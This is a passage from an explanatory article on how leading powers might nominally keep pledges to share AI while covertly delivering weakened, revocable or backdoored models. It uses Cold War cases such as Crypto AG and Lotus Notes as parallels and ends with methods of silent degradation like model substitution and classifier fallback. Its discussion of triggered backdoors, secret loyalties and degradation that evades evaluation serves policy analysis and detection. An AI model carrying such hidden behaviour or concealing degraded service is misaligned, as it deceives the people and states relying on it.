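# Hollow compliance with promises to share AI: weakened models, revocable access and hidden control

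## What is a promise to share AI, and when is its fulfilment hollow?

A promise to share artificial intelligence (AI), or sharing pledge, is a government's commitment, made in public or by treaty, to let other countries use the technology or profit from it. The state that makes the pledge is the leading power, whose companies or agencies hold the most capable AI. At present, the leading powers are mainly the United States and China. The state that relies on the pledge is the partner state, which would otherwise depend on whatever AI it could buy or download. Hollow compliance occurs when a leading power keeps to the wording of its pledge but withholds what made the pledge valuable. No confirmed case is publicly known of a state secretly giving a partner a weakened or rigged AI model, so the example that follows is invented.

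Suppose a leading power announces that its partners "will have our most advanced AI." It could deliver its newest model, under the right name and version number, after secretly training it to do badly at chip design and code-breaking. It could instead give a partner full use of the undamaged model over the internet, then switch the service off two years later during a trade dispute, after the partner has moved its tax office and hospitals onto it. Or it could ship the complete model for the partner to install in its own buildings, where it works very well, except that its advice favours the leading power's companies whenever a ministry uses it to compare bids. In each case, an official could plausibly claim that the partner had the leading power's most advanced AI.

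A partner in this position wants quality, continuity and independence. Quality means that its AI is as good as the leading power's own. It fails through degradation, when the provider makes the model, or its answers on some subjects, worse than its best. Continuity means that nobody outside the partner state can take the AI away. It fails through revocation, when the provider or its government withdraws access. Independence means that the AI serves only the partner. It fails when the model has hidden behaviour that serves someone else, such as a backdoor, which is active only when a particular trigger is present, or a secret loyalty, which is a standing disposition to favour its maker. An AI can have some of these properties without the others. The rigged adviser in the example is excellent on almost every task and cannot be taken away, but it is not independent.

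Judging the quality of a shared model requires a standard, and the provider's own model is an ambiguous one. A company may sell one version to the public while a stronger version is still in its laboratory or already in use by its own government. A partner that receives the public version then has the same model as the leading power's citizens but a weaker one than its government. Comparing the shared model with the provider's best is stricter, and safer for a partner concerned about security, but few pledges specify which version is the standard.

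### Models, weights and who holds them

The AI models discussed here, such as those behind chatbots, are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by running it on vast quantities of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its output. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, costs more than most states will spend. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) cite estimates of $78 million for the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a forecast of up to $1 billion for a single training run by 2027. After training, the weights can be copied as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough specialised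 chips can run the model without asking its developer.

Most users never receive that file. They have hosted access: the model stays on the provider's computers, and they reach it through an application such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), a channel by which one organisation's software sends requests to another's. When a ministry sends a question, the provider's software passes it to a model and returns an answer. The ministry does not see which model produced the answer, what instructions the provider added, or what the provider recorded, and the provider can change any of these from one request to the next.

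Dennis and colleagues sort what a state could share into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. A partner worried about hollow compliance can usefully divide these further by who ends up controlling what.

| Way of sharing | What the partner holds | What the leading power still controls | Property most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Funds it can spend on anything | The formula, and whether the next payment arrives | Continuity |
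| Hosted access | Permission to send requests | The model, the computers, the filters, the records and the off switch | All three |
| Rented computing power | Time on the provider's chips | The chips, the terms of use and the off switch | Continuity |
| Chips on the partner's soil | The hardware | Licences for replacements, and any controls inside the chips | Continuity, over years |
| Weights | A copy of the model to run and adapt | Knowledge of how training went, and whether a successor follows | Independence at once, quality with time |
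| Joint development | Staff, know-how and a share of decisions | Whatever the agreement leaves on its side, often the site and the chips | Depends on the agreement |

Money looks the hardest of these to corrupt, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that recipients may prefer it to in-kind gifts of equal value. But a company can keep a promise to share money and still give little or nothing. Under the Windfall Clause, proposed in 2019, AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of their profits above a threshold, which might be as high as a significant fraction of world output. A company whose profits never reached the threshold would owe nothing. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns, with the surplus to go to a non-profit. Dennis and colleagues noted that, by January 2025, the press was reporting that the company planned to abandon this arrangement.

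When a promise covers computing power, much depends on what kind the partner gets. A state that rents bare machines chooses its own models and software, whereas one that rents a ready-made platform leaves many of those choices to the provider. Dennis and colleagues count it as an advantage of cloud computing that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw it as needs change. That is an advantage for a donor running a development programme, but not for a partner that has moved its public services onto the same cloud. Chips on the partner's own soil are harder to take back, although researchers have proposed building monitoring or usage controls into future designs. The GovAI team thinks this idea still needs a good deal of research.

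Weights, by contrast, cannot be recalled once they have been widely copied. Analysts who worry about misuse object to releasing them because the model may prove dangerous, but the same irrevocability gives the partner continuity. The partner's copy does start to go out of date as soon as it arrives, and it is useless without the chips to run it, so a leading power that hands over weights but refuses export licences for hardware has shared very little. With hosted access, the provider can keep the model up to date without any effort by the partner, but can also end access within hours. No single form of sharing in the table secures all three properties, which is one reason a partner may reasonably want a mixture.

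### Who proposes sharing, and why

The GovAI report defines international AI benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic or wider social benefits, and it gives three motives for sharing. The first is growth and development. At late 2024 prices, moderate use of a leading model through an API (a million tokens, or word fragments, in and a million out each month) cost about $18, roughly 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices were falling fast, and Dennis and colleagues concede that markets may spread much of the benefit without help. If so, a sharing pledge is worth only what it adds to what a partner could get anyway. The second motive is technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and interests. The third is geopolitical, as the sharing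 state gains a larger market for its companies, support for its export controls, or other governments' adherence to its safety rules.

The leading power's motive affects what it has reason to hold back. A donor that cares about growth gains nothing from sharing a bad model, but one that cares about influence may welcome the partner's dependence. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that what looks harmful to someone seeking self-determination may look beneficial to a strategist. In their account, sharing can turn coercive even if the provider began in good faith. A state comes to rely more and more on foreign models for its economy and public services, and at some point the provider threatens to cut access unless the state adopts a certain policy, a threat that can work without being carried out.

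Some advocates want to share AI in exchange for restraint. Dennis and colleagues describe a version in which access to AI's benefits would depend on joining international safety agreements, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme offered civilian nuclear technology in return for limits on its use. In a wider bargain, states outside the frontier would give up their own risky AI programmes for a share of the proceeds and of useful technology. The provider would give access through a monitored channel so that it could limit what users do with the model and enforce its rules. If the promise is credible, the recipient may do better by cutting its own AI spending and enjoying the shared benefits than by entering a race it would probably lose. The leading power may object, however, because some models of competition imply that sharing particular technologies narrows the gap and tempts a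 laggard into a race it would otherwise have skipped.

This trade is lopsided because the partner gives up laboratories, engineers and years of accumulated skill that take a long time to rebuild, and usually receives access that the provider can weaken or end. Dennis and colleagues similarly argue that if a leading state reneges, a country that had planned around the promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than if nobody had promised it anything.

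Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known strategic version of the promise to share AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to win military superiority (the "stick") and offer AI's benefits (the "carrot") to a growing circle of countries that back its strategy for promoting democracy. Eventually even its adversaries would find it better to stop competing and accept the same terms. Max Tegmark's reply, *The AGI Entente Delusion* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), called the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security interests. A narrower worry for a state considering the offer is that, if the plan succeeds, nobody will be strong enough to make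 the coalition keep its promise.

Other advocates start from justice. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from transformative inventions, a standard they deliberately set higher than the opportunity to benefit. A pledge of "access" that leaves people no better off fails that standard, however it is worded. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) also write from the side of the countries that stand to be left out, but they accept limits on sharing, since one of the three pillars of their scheme is non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

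### What the United States and China offer

The current American offer dates from 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14320. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025), a fact sheet from the same day, describes the aim as exporting "full-stack" packages to allies and partners worldwide. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), lists five components: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Consortia of companies propose the packages, name the target countries, and explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. The US government supports the packages it selects with loans, guarantees, insurance and other finance. The Commerce Department formally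 opened the programme in October 2025, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*.

The order's entry for models reads only "AI models and systems". It does not specify how capable the models must be or how soon after their American release partners must receive them, so a consortium that packaged last year's model would satisfy the order. The stated purposes include both stronger relations with allies and "our continued technological dominance". Every proposal must comply with American export controls, and the closing provisions, which are standard in such orders, give no party a legally enforceable right against the United States. These terms are public, so a government that buys a package has had notice that export controls may affect it, as they affected foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* describes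 that episode as the extension of such controls from chips to AI services.

*Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, criticises the plan's offer for tying allies into "dependent tech ecosystems". It contrasts closed American models with Chinese ones that foreigners can modify and run on their own servers. That contrast was overstated even then. Dennis and colleagues had noted earlier in 2025 that users in more than 150 countries had downloaded openly available models, such as the American company Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times.

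China's offer puts more emphasis on continuity and independence. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls for helping the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI", and for open-source communities, shared infrastructure, joint laboratories and training. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training and seminar places over five years, along with centres for applying AI in partnership with regional groupings, as The Straits Times' *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum* reports. A day earlier, 29 countries had founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai. No Western country signed, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*.

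The Chinese plan is no firmer about quality than the American order. Its verbs are "encourage", "support" and "promote", and it does not promise that Chinese companies will keep publishing the weights of their best models. It also limits the open flow it calls for to "non-sensitive" technology resources, without saying who decides what is sensitive.

### Open limits, hollow compliance and plain breach

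Withholding something from a partner is not in itself hollow compliance. A leading power may announce that it will share its models except for the parts most relevant to national security, which Dennis and colleagues consider possible but hard to do. A partner that accepts this offer knows what it is getting. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already publish similar limits by listing the countries where they offer their services. When Dennis and colleagues checked in January 2025, all three lists left out China, Russia and Iran. At the other extreme, a leading power that promises ten years of service and ends it after two has simply broken its promise.

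Hollow compliance lies between a breach and an open limit. What the leading power delivers fits the wording of its promise but is less than the wording led the partner to expect, and the leading power did not disclose the difference before the partner came to rely on the promise. The same act can therefore be classed differently depending on the contract's wording. Sending a partner's difficult requests to a weaker model breaches a contract that names the stronger one, is an open limit if the contract provides for it, and is hollow if the contract promises only "our AI service".

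Some cases are hard to sort this way. A leading power might secretly weaken a model's knowledge of biology for fear that someone will use it to make a weapon. The motive is good, but a partner that has planned its vaccine research around the model is still misled. The power might object that publishing a list of the weakened subjects would reveal what is dangerous, but a general statement that the model has safety restrictions would do it little harm. A limit can also be disclosed and yet be so broad that the promise guarantees almost nothing. A clause reserving the right to suspend service "for reasons of national security" could cover almost any suspension, so a partner that signs it has been told, in effect, that it has no assurance of continued access.

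Vague pledges make hollow compliance easier because each undefined word lets the promiser deliver less. In "Our partners will have our most advanced AI", "have" could mean holding the weights or being allowed to send requests. "Most advanced" could refer to the day of the speech or the day of delivery, and to the best model in existence or the best on public sale. "AI" would cover a crop-advice application as well as the model underneath it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, call "sharing" and "benefits" nebulous and contested notions. They cite outer space as a warning, since the United Nations called for its exploration to benefit all humankind, yet most poorer countries remain far behind in using space technology.

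A promise may be vague without any intent to deceive. Models change within months, so a pledge that names one soon obliges the leading power to supply an outdated model, and a government that cannot foresee what its companies will build has some excuse for avoiding detail. A promise with exact figures can also be hollow. Xi's 5,000 places are easy to count, but a place could be a week of lectures or a year in a laboratory. Precise promises can also go unmet. Rich countries have long had a target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, but by the GovAI team's count only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded it in 2023. Because the target was precise, though, anyone could see which countries had fallen short. Even a precisely drafted pledge of equal model quality gives a partner that protection only if the partner can measure what it received.

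## Have states given partners weakened or compromised technology before?

States have supplied other countries with weakened or secretly compromised technology several times since the Second World War, and the recipients could seldom measure what they had received. Foreign intelligence services could read what users wrote with Crypto AG's cipher machines and the export edition of the office program Lotus Notes. The United States provided a weakened civilian signal for the Global Positioning System (GPS) until 2000, and sent weakened rocket launchers to Ukraine in 2022. There are also doubts about whether foreign buyers of the F-35 fighter can count on being able to keep using it. Few of these cases began with a public promise to share technology, since Crypto AG and Lotus sold ordinary commercial products and GPS was a free service, but in all of them a customer or ally depended on technology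 that another government understood better and could influence.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company founded by the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, made cipher machines. Daily Sabah (2020) reported that it supplied some 120 countries from the end of the Second World War to the beginning of this century, among them Iran, India, Pakistan and several South American states. The fullest official account of what those customers were buying is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. The committee noted that Swiss-based firms benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which is also why a foreign intelligence service might want to use one as cover.

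The American CIA and West Germany's BND each held half of Crypto AG's shares from 12 June 1970, and the CIA held all of them from 30 June 1994, according to the Crypto Museum, an online museum that advised the journalists on the case. The Swiss committee dates the German withdrawal slightly earlier, to the end of 1993. The American services had already been using the company for their own ends before 1970, with its owner's agreement.

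On the two services' orders, the company built weaknesses into machines meant for export. Anyone who knew the weaknesses could break the encryption with a realistic amount of effort. The machines still encrypted and decrypted messages correctly, so an owner had no reason to suspect from using one that a third party could read the text. According to the National Security Archive's *The CIA's 'Minerva' Secret* (2020), the South American military governments that took part in Operation Condor, a joint campaign of repression in the 1970s, relied on the machines without realising that the CIA owned the company.

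In 1977, Crypto AG's former head of research and development approached the Swiss federal police through acquaintances in the army leadership and told them that German and American intelligence owned the firm and had ordered the weaknesses in its machines. The police turned to the army's signals office, whose specialists recommended in April 1979 that someone obtain a suspect machine abroad and take it apart. They finally got a suitable one from a neighbouring state in 1982. A year later they concluded that they could neither prove nor finally refute the allegation. They had found a mismatch between the machine's logic circuits and the description in its user manual, so tampering remained possible. The office then concentrated on the machines in use in Switzerland and had no resources left for the police's question.

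Suspicion of Crypto AG returned in the 1990s. Iran held Hans Bühler, one of its sales engineers, for nine months and accused him of spying. He came home in January 1993, the company ended his employment that spring, and journalists took up his story. In 1994 the Swiss federal police questioned him again, along with 20 current and former employees and board members. Only two could tell them anything about manipulated machines, and the rest had just heard the rumours. The police gave up without establishing who owned the firm. The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned it, but its officers kept this from the responsible ministers and used their knowledge of the weak ciphers to read foreign messages themselves.

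Proof reached the public in February 2020, almost 50 years after the purchase and 43 years after the insider's warning. Reporters from the German broadcaster ZDF, The Washington Post and Swiss television had obtained a leaked secret CIA history of the operation. CIA officers called the operation the "intelligence coup of the century" in that history, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, linked to a 1995 press story and remarked that none of this was new. He was right that the suspicion was old, but the documents were new. The Swiss committee's members obtained the same history and had no doubt that it was authentic, although they found some of its details about Switzerland vague or wrong. The Swiss intelligence service's own files match the history on the main points, foreign ownership and weak export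 machines.

The Swiss authorities fared much better than Crypto AG's other customers. Every check that the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation could find indicated that the company had never sold them a weak machine. Swiss specialists could examine what they bought and even influence its design, which the committee considered possible only with a supplier that develops and builds its equipment in the country. Buying from a domestic supplier did not guarantee security, however. Another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure devices to the federal government and two large companies, though the authorities learned of the flaws and fixed them. The committee concluded that a government can secure its ciphers only with a domestic industry, and that the skill of checking a cipher cannot be separated from the skill of breaking one.

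Switzerland's reaction to the scandal put its own encryption industry at risk. The economics ministry suspended the general export licences of Crypto AG's successor companies, and in June 2020 the government postponed decisions on their individual applications until a criminal investigation had ended. The Swiss army relied on one of those companies for encryption, but the defence ministry did not begin seriously studying the effects of losing them until September.

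### The export edition of Lotus Notes

Lotus Notes was an e-mail and document program from Lotus, a subsidiary of IBM. American rules in the 1990s kept strong encryption out of exported software, and Lotus negotiated a compromise with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The NSA had already failed to persuade manufacturers to build in its Clipper chip, according to the press article *Lotus, NSA sing in same key* (24 January 1996). Manufacturers had also refused any scheme that required them to give decryption keys to third parties for safekeeping.

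The compromise gave the NSA part of every key used in the International Edition. Notes encrypted each message with a random 64-bit key, so an eavesdropper would have to try up to 2^64 possibilities, or about 18 billion billion. The International Edition also encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key from the US government and attached the result, the "Workfactor Reduction Field", to the message. The NSA held the matching private key, so it could recover the 24 bits and had only 2^40 possibilities left to try, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tested a billion keys a second would need up to 585 years for the full search and about 18 minutes for the NSA's. Lotus acknowledged that the North American Edition had no such field in an explanation that a mailing-list user reposted in *Re: Lotus Notes* (1996). The company added that it still opposed the regulations that made the complexity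 necessary.

In Sweden the arrangement became front-page news on 18 November 1997. Laurin and Froste (1997), in *Secret Swedish E-Mail Can Be Read by the U.S.A*, reported in the daily Svenska Dagbladet that Notes was less secure than most of its 400,000 to 500,000 Swedish users believed. The users included members of parliament and about 15,000 tax agency staff. Officials had apparently not known about the NSA's share of the key until thousands of people in government and industry were already using Notes. According to Totten (2007), *Only NSA can listen, so that's OK*, a blog's copy of an older article, Lotus did not deny the story but maintained that the American government would not misuse its access. Lotus and its encryption supplier RSA afterwards took their 1996 papers on the scheme off their websites, according to the same article.

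Whether this counts as deception is debatable. Lotus had announced the scheme in a press release and at an American technical conference almost 22 months before the Swedish story, so a diligent buyer could have known. The International Edition also gave better protection against everyone except the American government than other software that companies could legally export. But the announcement, though it would satisfy a lawyer, did not reach the people who chose software for Swedish ministries, and by the time they understood the limit, their staff depended on the product.

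A technically skilled user could also confirm the scheme. Adam, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, examined the Notes software and found the NSA's public key in it, under the name "Big Brother", though he had not yet worked out the key's numerical value. He knew what to look for because Lotus had described the design.

### Rocket launchers for Ukraine

In June 2022 the United States began sending Ukraine HIMARS, truck-mounted launchers that fire satellite-guided rockets almost 50 miles. The same launcher can normally fire ATACMS, a ballistic missile with a range of up to nearly 200 miles. Ukraine wanted ATACMS, but American officials refused because they feared that strikes deep inside Russia would widen the war. On 5 December 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had also secretly modified the launchers so that they could not fire long-range missiles into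 Russia. The newspaper's sources were US officials, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2022). By late November the Pentagon had delivered or planned to deliver 38 launchers, according to TWZ's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can't Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*.

The launchers still served the purpose for which President Biden had offered them, which was to help Ukraine defend itself without striking into Russia. Ukraine had agreed to that limit, and Newser's *US Didn't Buy Ukraine's Promise on Supplied Weapons*, citing the Journal, reports that it had "honored that pledge". So the alteration took away nothing that Ukraine was using. It guarded against Ukraine later changing its mind or getting missiles from another supplier.

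The case is a useful example of a defect that a recipient cannot discover through use, because a Ukrainian crew with no ATACMS to load had no occasion to learn that its launcher would reject one. Much remains uncertain, since the public evidence is one newspaper's account of what officials said, and "secretly" may mean only that the public did not know. If the Americans had told Ukraine's commanders, both governments knew about the limit and it was being kept secret only from others.

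### GPS and Galileo

The United States openly weakened GPS for everyone abroad. A GPS receiver works out its position by timing signals from several satellites, each of which broadcasts the time and its own location. The signals travel at the speed of light, so an error of 100 billionths of a second in a satellite's clock throws off the measured distance by about 30 metres. *SA Discontinued*, by the journal editor Alfred Leick, explains that under a policy called Selective Availability, the American operators deliberately made the clocks irregular and altered the broadcast data on the satellites' orbits. Only the US military could use the system's full accuracy. Civilian receivers were accurate to about 100 metres under the policy and to 10 metres or better after it ended, according to the aviation journalist Ramon Lopez.

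The degradation of GPS signals was public knowledge. GPS experts had debated the practice's merits since it began, and any surveyor could detect it by placing a receiver at a known position and watching the reading wander. President Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) ended the practice from midnight on 1 May 2000. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) presented the change as a benefit to civil and commercial users worldwide.

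The Pentagon still had White House approval to bring the errors back in particular regions, so foreign users depended on American policy for the better signal. In September 2007 the government announced that it would buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. Its stated reason, on the government page *Selective Availability*, was that this would make the decision of 2000 permanent and remove a source of uncertainty that had worried civil users around the world. The United States kept control of the satellites, but giving up the ability to weaken the signal in this way reassured users more than repeating its promise could have.

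European governments wanted a satellite navigation system that they controlled. The European Commission proposed Galileo, a civilian system, in 1999, while the United States was still degrading the GPS signal under a policy called Selective Availability. European Union transport ministers approved Galileo's development in March 2002, almost two years after Clinton had ended that policy, so the degraded signal cannot be the whole explanation. It had shown Europeans the risk of depending on a foreign military system, and they still depended on that system after the signal improved. Advocates also expected Galileo to bring work and sales to European industry. Galileo began offering initial services in December 2016.

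### The F-35 and its supposed kill switch

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter, and 20 countries have joined the programme that builds and supports it. Early in 2025, as relations between Washington and its allies worsened, a claim spread on social media that the United States could disable exported jets remotely. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that two allies had said publicly they were reconsidering their future fighter needs. On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 office responded that "there is no kill switch". On its page *There Is No Kill Switch*, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, traced the claim to an unsubstantiated rumour.

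Several specialists thought the rumour missed the real problem. In Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025), an analyst named Wheeler pointed out that the jet needs constant upgrades under American control to operate in combat. He argued that if the United States delayed them, a jet or even a whole fleet could become inoperable. *Will Lockheed's F-35 become a casualty of Donald Trump?* (2025), from the British defence institute RUSI, noted that many customers depend on mission data files, which help the aircraft recognise threats such as enemy radars. TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* added that Lockheed Martin and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney keep key data rights, and that the supply chain centres on the United States. Turkish companies lost their place in that chain after Washington expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying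 a Russian air-defence system.

Lockheed Martin answered that it delivers all the infrastructure and data that customers need to sustain the aircraft. The Pentagon office said that it remained committed to providing full functionality and support. These statements do not contradict the critics. A buyer with enough access could investigate whether a jet contains a switch, but no inspection can show whether the data and parts will keep coming, because that depends on future decisions in Washington.

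### How the weaknesses came to light

| Case | Did the supplier conceal it? | How users found out | Time before they knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Yes | An insider, then press rumours, then a leaked CIA history | 50 years from the purchase to proof | Swiss inquiry and a halt to successor firms' exports |
| Lotus Notes | No, but many users did not know | A newspaper story about a published design | 22 months after the announcement | A public row in Sweden |
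| HIMARS | Yes, from the public at least | Officials talked to reporters | About six months after the first deliveries | Ukraine kept using the launchers |
| GPS | No | The United States said so, and anyone could measure it | None | Europe built Galileo |
| F-35 | No hidden control has come to light | Public argument over a known dependence | Not applicable | Some buyers reconsidered |

People with inside knowledge exposed the two covert cases, not tests by the recipients. The Swiss army's signals office analysed an exported cipher machine in 1982–83 but reached no conclusion, even though its specialists had a specific allegation to check and a machine to dismantle. Inspection worked better where the examiner knew the design, as Adam did with Notes, or where the buyer had a say in it, as Switzerland did with its own cipher machines.

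The machines remained in service even after the former head of research correctly named the owners in 1977 and press stories repeated the charge in the 1990s. Swiss intelligence has been able to read messages from rigged machines since 2002, according to Swissinfo. Customers may have disbelieved the rumours or had no alternative they trusted more. An unproven suspicion is also a weak reason for replacing every cipher machine in a foreign service.

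How partners responded depended heavily on their means. The European Union could afford its own satellites, but Ukraine, at war, had no substitute for the launchers. An F-35 customer that has retrained its pilots and rebuilt its bases cannot change aircraft quickly.

These cases cannot show how often states give partners weakened or compromised technology, because they leave out operations that were never exposed, probably including the best-run ones. The cases are also all American, apart from West Germany's share in Crypto AG. This is partly because the United States supplied so much equipment, but also because American archives, officials and newspapers make its secrets easier to learn than those of China or Russia. The lack of Chinese cases is therefore not evidence that a Chinese offer of technology carries less risk.

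### How far the comparison carries to AI

The Swiss engineers who opened the cipher machine could compare its circuits with the manual, and a mismatch was at least a clue. An AI model has no such description, because its behaviour emerges from its weights and even its developers cannot tell what each one does. The NSA's key in Notes was a separate, named item in the software, whereas a bias in a model's advice need not be stored in any one place. Like a weak cipher, hidden behaviour that appears only under a rare trigger would also be hard to detect, since a partner could use the model every day without seeing anything wrong.

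In other ways AI is easier to examine than these older products. A partner can put thousands of questions to a model in an afternoon and compare its answers with those of rival models, while the Swiss needed about three years to get one suitable machine. A general weakness like that of GPS should therefore be easier to notice than a rigged cipher. But the surveyor could check a GPS receiver against a point of known position, and a partner has no equivalent check if the leading power's best model is still in a laboratory. The partner also may not think to ask about the one subject on which the provider has weakened the model, much as a crew without long-range missiles never tried to fire one.

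Selective Availability also affected every civilian user equally, so surveyors, airlines and foreign governments all had reason to measure it and complain. The altered launchers went to a single country. A provider of hosted AI can weaken its service for everyone or for one customer, and singling out a customer requires no factory or separate product line. The provider can also change the service after the customer has tested it, whereas a cipher machine stayed the same until someone replaced it, so a finding about it remained valid.

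The F-35 is the closest match for a model that a partner runs itself, because the jet needs frequent updates. The jets would keep flying for a time without American data and parts, and a partner with a copy of the weights could keep running its model as it aged. A partner with only hosted access would lose the model as soon as it was cut off. The F-35 dispute also suggests that a leading power could truthfully deny having secret control while its partners remained almost as exposed as if it had it.

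Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, took almost 15 years to go from ministers' approval to its first services, and navigation signals did not become obsolete in that time. A partner that took as long to replace a suspect AI supplier would have to catch up with technology that changes every few months. The remedy recommended in Switzerland, a domestic industry, works only for products that a small rich country can make itself. Few partner states could afford to train a frontier model, so most would have to protect themselves while still using somebody else's.

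## How could a partner be given a weaker model without being told?

A leading power could give a partner a weaker AI model by releasing it to the partner late, putting a smaller model behind the same name, sending requests on certain subjects to an older model, or lowering the quality of answers on those subjects while the model seems to work normally. The last would be the hardest for a partner to notice. It is also the best documented, because Anthropic briefly did it to users of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and said so publicly. That was a company's decision about all its customers, and no state is known to have done the same to a partner.

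### Later delivery

A partner that receives each model some months after the leading power's own agencies has a worse model in the meantime. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to a small group of organisations that defend critical systems, through Project Glasswing. Other customers waited until 9 June for a model of that class. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the June models, gives Mythos Preview a score of 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test in which models repair real software. Opus 4.8, the best Claude model on general sale before June, scored 69.2%.

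Other customers knew they were waiting for Mythos Preview because Anthropic had announced it. A partner cannot measure its delay if the leading power keeps the newer model secret. Even a known delay is hard to interpret, because providers also hold models back for safety testing or because they lack computing power. At the June launch, Anthropic warned subscribers that it might have to remove Fable 5 from their plans after two weeks, until it had more capacity.

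### A smaller model under the same name

A provider can change a hosted model without changing the name that customers see. It can store the weights with fewer digits, substitute a smaller model trained to imitate the original, or let the model do less work before it answers. Each of these saves money but can make the answers worse. A provider might do this at busy times to save chips, so a partner that noticed a decline could not infer a political motive.

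Small declines are also hard to tell from ordinary variation. The organisation that maintains Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, measured OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81%. Anthropic ran the same model with the same settings and got 83%. A compressed version that lost two points could therefore pass for the original in a single run. Statistical comparison of many answers can sometimes expose a substitution, though.

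Changes to the software around a model can have a similar effect. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, recalled developers' complaints earlier in the year that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and that the tool performed worse afterwards.

### Filters that send some subjects to a weaker model

A provider can weaken a service on only a few subjects. It uses a classifier, a separate AI system that identifies the subject of each request. The main model answers requests on most subjects, and the provider refuses the others or sends them to a weaker model, a practice called fallback. A ministry whose staff mostly translate documents and draft letters would notice nothing wrong, while its few vaccine researchers would be using the weaker model.

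Anthropic already gives different customers different versions of one model, and does so openly. According to its announcement of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two products share the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic gives it only to vetted organisations and planned to enlarge that group in consultation with the US government. For selected biologists, the company planned to lift the biology and chemistry filter but keep the one for cybersecurity.

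Anthropic published scores for both configurations and for the fallback model, in per cent:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (easier repairs) | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a desktop computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |

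A customer who looked only at software repair would conclude that Fable 5 was as good as Mythos 5. On Terminal-Bench, the filters interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, Opus 4.8 finished them, and the score was closer to Opus's than to Mythos's. The test has only 89 tasks, so chance may explain part of the gap with Mythos. In cybersecurity, the filters remove nearly all of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports that the two perform much alike.

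Anthropic was open about these tiers. It gave the two configurations different names because their safeguards differ, and its announcement listed most of the restricted subjects. A leading power could use the same arrangement less openly. It could supply the filtered version and tell the partner that this was "the same model" its own cyber defenders used, which would be true of the weights but not of the safeguards.

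Fable 5's users can also tell when a fallback happens. Anthropic's applications show a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The API blocks the request and returns a reason, and developers can choose to have a weaker model answer instead. The routing would work without these notices, so a provider could hide a fallback just by leaving them out.

### The trouble for independent evaluators

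Even announced fallbacks made Fable 5 difficult to measure, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Evaluators who used the API had to decide whether to count a refusal as a failure or let Opus 4.8 attempt the task.

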